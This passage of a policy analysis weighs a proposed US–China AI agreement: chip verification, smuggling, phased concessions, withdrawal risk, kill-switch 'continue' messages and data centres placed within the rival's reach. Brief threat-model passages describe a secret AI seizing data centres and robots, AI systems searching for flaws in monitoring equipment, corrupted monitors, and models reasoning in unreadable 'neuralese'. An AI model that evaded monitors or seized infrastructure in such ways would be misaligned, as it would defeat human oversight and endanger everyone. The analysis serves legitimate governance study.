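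Smuggling is a good test of the estimate, because sales records show the first buyer, who may not be the current owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total compute. To miss only 1.5 percent of China's chips, inspectors would have to find more than 95 percent of the smuggled ones, even if they found all the others.

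Epoch AI's estimate is also quite uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If China had about 2 million in all, 1.5 percent would be only 30,000. Outside estimates are far too imprecise to reveal whether a stock of that size is missing.

Plan A's supporters can reasonably answer that inspectors would have access to factories, company records and staff, so they would not rely on outside estimates. The agreement in the scenario also begins several years from now. By then China should have many more chips, and those smuggled before 2026 will be old and make up a smaller share. That helps only if smuggling slows and auditors reach Chinese factories before much new production disappears. The 98.5 percent figure is plausible for a scheme that starts early and gets full cooperation, but it looks too high as a forecast of what inspectors would achieve in China today.

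Under the same estimate, a covert project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the replies to Mowshowitz, a defender of the estimate argues that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the agreement, even if the cheating government had planned well ahead. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI models for its research, because inspectors would monitor their use. The defender gives it about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts by 2040 without being caught.

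Much of this depends on how fast AI research reduces the compute needed for a given ability. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a covert project with a thirtieth of the compute could do what the leaders did before the agreement in about three years. If it falls tenfold each year, the project would need about 18 months. These figures assume that the project has access to every improvement, and reaching the old frontier would not in itself give it a decisive lead. Still, they show that a decade is realistic only if Plan A slows research on algorithms, as intended.

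In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader observed that an unexpected breakthrough would become more dangerous as the world's compute kept growing, because a good new idea would have far more chips to run on. Another participant thought such a breakthrough unlikely, because most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute.

The participants also disagreed over whether hidden chips would be more dangerous if the two countries shut down chip production altogether. One thought 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but could matter a lot in a world with almost no other chips. Another argued that hidden chips would be more dangerous under Plan A, because a secret AI could seize the data centres and robots that the agreement had allowed countries to build. Without them, it would have to build its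 own industrial base, which others would probably notice.

How much the missing 1.5 percent matters also depends on the limit. Under a draft treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, 30,000 hidden H100s could exceed the cap in less than half a day. The same chips would matter little under Plan A, at least at first. A government might therefore tolerate missing that many chips under one agreement but not the other.

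The closest figure to q in Plan A is the 10 percent chance of a successful covert project, not the 1.5 percent of missing chips. In the invented example, with the secrecy costs of strict inspection, a q of 0.10 leaves the United States at +1 and China at −2, so no payment would close the gap. Plan A's supporters would object that avoiding a catastrophe is worth far more than the example's B of 6 or 4. If both governments agreed with them, an agreement could survive a q of 0.10 quite easily. They would also expect a covert project to become less likely over time as detection improves. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the risk could eventually rise instead, because once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, nobody will be able to verify that a country is not training one.

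### Which concession belongs with which stage

The example suggests an order for the concessions. With a loss of 40, a secrecy cost of 1 and a payment of 2, the United States should not pay until the chance of missed cheating falls to 7.5 percent or less. China, in turn, should not reveal its most sensitive sites before it has received anything. The two governments could address both problems by exchanging access and payment in stages and keeping the early duties small.

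Declarations would be too weak to support a cap, but they could support a promise to announce large training runs in advance, which Daley considers a weaker but more plausible bargain. Each country would be free to continue training, so an undeclared run would do less damage than a violation of a cap. With invented values of B = 2, L = 5 and q = 0.20, the United States would have a net gain of 1 if declarations revealed none of its secrets, and China would have a net gain of 0 if it lost secrets worth 1. A small addition, such as joint evaluation or shared safety research, might be enough to persuade Beijing. Daley adds that advance notice is attractive only while neither government expects a short lead to become permanent, because a country that expected to win outright would prefer surprise.

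**Site sensors** could sensibly be traded for access to rented computing outside mainland China, because Washington could increase Chinese companies' allowance once sensors at a few commercial sites were working and cut it quickly if China switched them off. The United States would keep the data already collected, so China would want limits on what the sensors record and how long anyone keeps the data. Daley proposes letting the inspected country check exactly what has been collected and disclosed.

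A quota of chips delivered in instalments would naturally begin when inspections do, since they supply the chip count that a ratio-based quota depends on. If China refused a visit or the count did not match its declaration, Washington could withhold the next batch while the two governments investigated. The quota would have to stay modest until inspectors had found most of the undeclared chips, for the same reasons that Plan A's estimate is doubtful.

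*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, describes hardware that would let users prove they had not misused their chips without revealing other data. If it worked, Washington could sell China chips too powerful for an ordinary quota, provided that they stayed in monitored data centres. Because the chips offered as payment would include this safeguard, they would add less to American losses if China cheated. China would have to be satisfied that the hardware contained no backdoor, which would probably mean letting its engineers examine the design and test the hardware themselves.

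Chipmaking equipment fits none of these stages well, because China could use it to make chips that no American supplier had recorded. The strongest case for relaxing controls on the equipment would be a long record of successful checks inside Chinese chip factories.

If the two governments wanted a cap before less intrusive equipment was ready, they would have to rely on the access China least wants to grant, so Washington would have to offer a larger payment. If they waited for the equipment, the payment could be smaller, but by then there would be more chips to find.

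The two governments could shorten the wait by testing equipment together before agreeing on a limit. An international group of scientists did this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, working for two decades on methods that negotiators later included in it. Daley wants the AI version to work in short cycles that could begin separately in each country, measuring how much each device detects, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Those measurements would provide estimates of q and E, but the governments would still have to decide how much they stand to lose.

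## Whether either side would keep the bargain

Even if the two governments found terms that both preferred to no agreement, and inspectors never missed a violation, either government could still withdraw a few years later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A government can promise to accept a restriction, but it cannot guarantee that its successors will keep the promise, or that it will keep the promise itself if circumstances change.

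The invented values used earlier for Plan A show how this could happen. Winning the race is worth 100, a lasting tie 60, and losing or a catastrophe nothing. At signing, Washington puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and its chance of winning otherwise at 65 percent. Racing is then worth 52, so Washington prefers the tie. Five years later, safety research has cut the risk to 5 percent. Racing is now worth about 62, so Washington would do better to leave. If the agreement had meanwhile helped China enough to give it the 65 percent chance instead, Beijing would want to leave. In both cases, inspectors would have no violation to report because neither country had cheated.

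In this example, the agreement achieves its aim of buying time to make AI safer, and this causes it to fail. Safer AI makes the race less frightening, so both countries have less reason to avoid it. Safer AI might also make the tie more valuable, since both countries would be richer, but that might not be enough to keep them in the agreement.

Friedman argues that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, is more suspicious of China. It argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while speeding itself up. Good inspections would make it hard for China to speed up in secret, but they would not stop it from complying until it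 had caught up and then openly leaving the agreement.

### How long an agreement might last

Recent arms control gives little reason for confidence that either side would keep the bargain. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer 2026) reports that the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of treaties over the past 20 years. Some strategists had come to consider the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles too constraining.

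New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* recounts that Russia suspended it in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump declined to take up a proposal from Vladimir Putin, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). A similar quarrel between the US and China over Taiwan could end inspections of data centres even if both were still obeying the AI limits.

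The United States was the first to abandon the Iran nuclear deal. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. Chinese officials considering a trade of inspections for chips would have good reason to study this case, because Iran did what it had promised and lost the sanctions relief anyway.

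Plan A's supporters do not assume their agreement would do much better. Friedman takes the 48 percent estimate of collapse or serious impairment within ten years from the project's own analysis, but does not name the document. The most likely source is "Deal Decline", a supplement that the *AI 2040* site lists among its analyses of the plan's policies. The estimate includes impairment that could fall well short of collapse, so it is not the probability that the agreement would end.

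Spread evenly over the decade, a 48 percent risk is about 6 percent a year, or 18 percent over the first three years. The true risk would probably peak after elections and whenever one country made a breakthrough.

### Small steps

Phasing addresses the problem by limiting how much each side risks at each step. China opens a few sites, the United States releases some chips, and neither goes further until the other has delivered. Either government can respond to a violation within weeks, without anyone's permission, by withholding its next concession, which is usually less burdensome than imposing a punishment.

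A government keeps the bargain for the value of the steps still to come. Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 1 unit a year, and a government that cheats gets nothing more from it. If the agreement has a 94 percent chance of surviving each year, the expected future benefit is about 16 units, so a government should forgo any one-off gain from cheating that is smaller than that. If it thinks the annual chance of survival is only 80 percent, the expected benefit falls to 4. A government that expects the agreement to collapse therefore has more reason to cheat, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to expect collapse.

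This works well for advance notice of training runs, sensors and early chip deliveries, where a single violation gains a country little, but badly if one step could bring a country within reach of superintelligence, because the gain from cheating might then exceed all the agreement's remaining benefits. It also works badly near a known end date, such as 2040 in Plan A, when few future benefits remain.

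The scenario, as quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that agreements will become more stable once lie detection works well on people, because a leader who planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. That might help a lot with covert projects, but a leader could pass the test honestly and then decide six months later to leave the agreement.

### Snapback and benefits that expire

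Snapback became well known through the Iran deal. A participant could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move. By then Iran had spent years enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limit, and restoring sanctions could not undo the experience it had gained.

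Snapback of chip controls would be simpler in one way, because the US Commerce Department could restore its own rules within days, without a vote abroad. China would then stop receiving new chips. Washington would normally want to restore the controls if it caught China cheating, but American chip companies would not want this. Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips. Making the return automatic would help, because the companies would have to persuade officials to stop a process already under way.

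Someone would still have to decide whether a violation had occurred. If Washington decided alone, China would again face the conditional approval that the Fudan analysts objected to. If both governments had to agree, China could block the finding. Both governments might accept a panel of outside experts for a narrow question, such as whether 2,000 chips are missing from a warehouse. The panel would find it much harder to decide whether a new training method violated the spirit of the agreement.

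Salib and Goldstein would threaten to throttle trade to get China to sign, and the same threat could serve as a broader snapback if China broke the deal. Throttling trade would hurt China more than losing chips would. But it would also hurt American businesses more, and China could respond by restricting critical minerals, so Washington might hesitate to do it over anything short of a flagrant violation.

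China has fewer restrictions it could reimpose if the United States broke the agreement. It could shut out American inspectors in a day, as Russia did, but Washington would lose only information. China would presumably lose access to American data centres too, just when it most needed to know what was happening in them. Restricting mineral exports is probably its best means of retaliation, and an agreement that ignored them would give Washington most of the power to enforce it.

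Another approach is to let each benefit expire unless both sides renew it. Chip licences and contracts for rented computing already suit this, since the benefit stops by default and nobody has to impose a penalty. But a benefit can also lapse because of a budget fight, an election or a president looking for leverage on tariffs. If each annual renewal had a 90 percent chance of getting through American politics when China had complied, the chance of ten in a row would be about 35 percent, and Beijing would value the benefit less as a result. Automatic renewal after a clean inspection report would be fairer, if the inspectors could finish on time.

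### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A relies on a much harsher remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction". It would place nearly all American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within the rival's reach. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival to keep working. If either country found that the other had broken the agreement, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

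The name comes from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. Forethought sees three weaknesses in the AI version.

**Detection might be too slow.** With enough compute, an intelligence explosion could be over in days. A government planning one would first corrupt the monitoring equipment, then start in secret and keep copying the new model weights and research to a safe place. Even if the rival destroyed the data centres halfway through, the cheating government would have a decisive lead in the race to rebuild. It might also use millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to look for flaws in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because the people strengthening the equipment have to look for the same flaws.

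The response might also be too slow. The cheating government could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes banning each country from keeping any military presence near its own data centres or near the country that hosts them.

That would not solve the problem of a third power. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. Neither country alone could then stop Europe, and China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

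**The injured government might choose not to act.** Forethought worries about this most. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation is supposed to stop a country from striking first, but this agreement needs the injured country to strike first, and the same fear would discourage it. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and join the race.

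A cheating country that lost its data centres could quickly replace them if its chip factories were intact, and one with billions of robots could quickly build new factories. Plan A therefore lets each country threaten the other's factories and robots as well as its data centres. Carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy of both countries.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that carrying out the threat of destruction would leave the injured country with 20 on the earlier scale, and that it would have a 30 percent chance of winning a race that did not end in catastrophe. It should then carry out the threat only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above one in three. A cheating government would have little to fear from the threat if it doubted that its rival thought the risk was that high.

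Enforcing the agreement through destruction would weaken China's own position, because each country would fall back on the chips it keeps in storage, returning China to a 10 to 1 disadvantage. An American president who regretted signing would be tempted to carry out the destruction even if China had done nothing wrong, since it would restore much of the old American lead.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same fear in reverse. China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. Or it might refuse to sign because an unstable American president could trigger the destruction on a whim. Nuclear powers can detect incoming missiles by radar, the critique adds, while warning under this deal would be more like having a panel of experts argue over whether anyone had launched.

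Forethought suggests taking the decision to bomb the data centres away from people as the stock of compute grows, and programming highly reliable AI systems to attack when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm from the monitoring system could then cause an economic disaster.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes a gentler kind of automatic commitment, in which AI agents follow a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. This could prevent some violations without anyone having to retaliate. But each government would have to prove that all its important agents were built this way, and a government intent on cheating would use agents that weren't.

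Withholding the "continue" messages looks like the most usable part of the scheme. Stopped chips can start again, so a government could pause some of its rival's data centres over a serious dispute without wrecking either economy. This would work only if the rival had not tampered with the mechanism, and China would still have to accept a foreign kill switch on chips its economy relied on.

### What builds up during the pause

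Plan A slows down progress in AI methods from about 2030 but lets the world keep adding chips. Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder piled up in a city while a fire waits outside. Compute would grow about fivefold a year until 2034, then more slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought puts the two together:

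| | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, compared with 2030 | 1 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Speed of an intelligence explosion, compared with 2030 | 1 | about 25 | about 600 |
| Time needed, if it would have taken a year in 2030 | 1 year | about 2 weeks | less than a day |

Unused methods would also accumulate, because companies would publish even those that the governments then banned as too dangerous. A country that left the agreement could apply all the banned methods at once. The plan also helps more companies and countries catch up, so more of them would be able to try.

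These changes weaken the agreement while it is still in force, making it harder to trust and more dangerous to break. In 2030, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have months to investigate. By the late 2030s it might have only hours, and if it thought its rival was about to break the agreement, it would be tempted to do so first.

How much this matters depends on how bad the race would have been without a deal. Forethought observes that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making a later one a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, Plan A would have supplied the missing compute, and its collapse could leave the world much worse off than if nobody had signed.

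Plan A's supporters chose this risk partly because they expect a complete halt to fail too. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. The supporters would rather use the time to make progress under supervision. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that an agreement that allows progress would last longer than one that forbids it, which is far from certain given the 48 percent estimate.

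This is why Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first. If such an agreement collapsed after ten years, countries would have roughly the chips they started with, so the race that followed would be slower.

This reduces safety. Developers with plenty of compute can get high performance from very large models that reason in words people can read, but those with less may have to rely on smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read directly. Better methods are also easier to steal than chips, so they would help covert projects. Forethought proposes tighter security, and methods that work well only at very large scale or on the chips of legal projects.

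Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but makes a good argument that limiting hardware first keeps more options open. Countries that did so could add data centres later if unreadable models proved too dangerous, whereas countries that built the data centres first would have to tear down very valuable property if monitoring turned out not to work. Limiting hardware would still face Beijing's objection to freezing the American lead.

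### Settling disputes

Plan A has no fixed procedure for settling disagreements, which matters more once each country can destroy the other's compute. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and contrasts Plan A with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than raw power would.

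Kokotajlo replied that muddling through case by case would still be better than the present situation, but the critic continued to think the missing procedure would keep governments from signing. A senior official in Beijing or Washington faces a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI. Under Plan A, that official would accept a definite danger, because the country's greatest rival could cripple its economy. The critic's argument seems stronger. Kokotajlo compares the plan with a race he considers extremely dangerous, but the official may think that race is going fairly well.

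Besides the council, MIRI's draft treaty has a technical body whose head can change key limits for up to thirty days in an emergency, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Adding that power would improve Plan A. In the scenario's 2031 dispute over models that keep learning after release, the technical head could then ban the method for a month while the two governments negotiated.

If the two governments still disagreed after the month, a default rule would decide whether the method was allowed. If a disputed method stayed banned until both governments approved it, Washington could hold up a Chinese advance indefinitely. If it became legal unless both objected, Beijing could ignore American fears. Scher and colleagues can choose to keep disputed methods banned because their treaty aims to stop progress. Plan A is supposed to allow progress, so either default would favour one side whenever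 a new method appeared.

A forum for complaints is not enough, either. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had one, but that commission failed to resolve concerns about compliance, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*. An AI agreement would at least need penalties that fit ordinary violations, such as a delayed shipment for a late declaration. Otherwise the injured government would have to choose between a complaint and an economic catastrophe, and would nearly always choose the complaint.

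### Congress, presidents and the Party

Plan A's agreement runs from 2029 to 2040, with American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. A new president could undo an executive agreement as easily as Trump left the Iran deal. A treaty would be more durable, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

The Deep Cuts Commission considers ratified treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty guided American policy for more than two decades before President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. That would be long enough for most AI agreements if AI developed as slowly as missile defence, but it is developing faster.

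Friedman points out that after ratification, Congress would still have to pass laws and provide money, while courts dealt with claims from the companies that own the laboratories and data centres. State governments influence the building of data centres and their power supply. Any of these could slow or weaken the agreement. But the domestic laws may also make it last longer, because a president who wanted to leave would have more to undo.

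American voters currently give politicians some reason to support limits on AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But the poll did not measure whether they would accept Chinese inspectors or a smaller US lead. People who worry about jobs and electricity bills may also lose interest in limits once those problems ease, or blame the agreement if growth slows.

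Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that people who disagree about AI agree now on a list of alarming events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, and commit to taking a slowdown more seriously if enough of them happen. Sceptics could accept because they expect none of these events to happen. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such a promise and why anyone should expect them to honour it. Developers have already rushed ahead after several events that people used to regard as obvious warnings.

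China may not be the steadier partner, even though its government changes less often. Xi would turn 87 in 2040, so an agreement of this length would probably have to survive a Chinese succession too, and no Chinese court or legislature could hold the leadership to its promise.

Friedman thinks the Chinese system is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure of military work, or outside limits on the Party's discretion. A leader who thought inspections were weakening the Party's control might end them even if the agreement was helping China abroad.

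### The countries that make and host the chips

The two governments could not keep the bargain without other countries' help. Almost all the firms that matter for making advanced chips are in the United States, China or what Astral Codex Ten calls "client states kept on very short leashes". It expects the two powers simply to tell them whom to supply. Washington has persuaded allies to restrict sales to China before, but Plan A would require them to admit Chinese auditors to their factories and accept limits on sales to all buyers.

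Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to use their leverage to demand technology, exemptions and security guarantees, and they could do so again whenever the agreement came up for revision. A supplier that stayed outside the agreement could also make a lot of money by selling to whichever country wanted to cheat, so Washington and Beijing would have to keep giving it incentives to cooperate.

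Canada and Mongolia would have to accept still more. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, could not see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, especially if Washington had chosen Canada because the data centres would be easy to attack there. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the economics work out. He may be right about the construction, but a Canadian government would also have to let the United States destroy the data centres, possibly at a few hours' notice. It would have a strong reason to ask for more time, because Canada would lose the jobs and tax revenue that had persuaded voters to accept the data centres.
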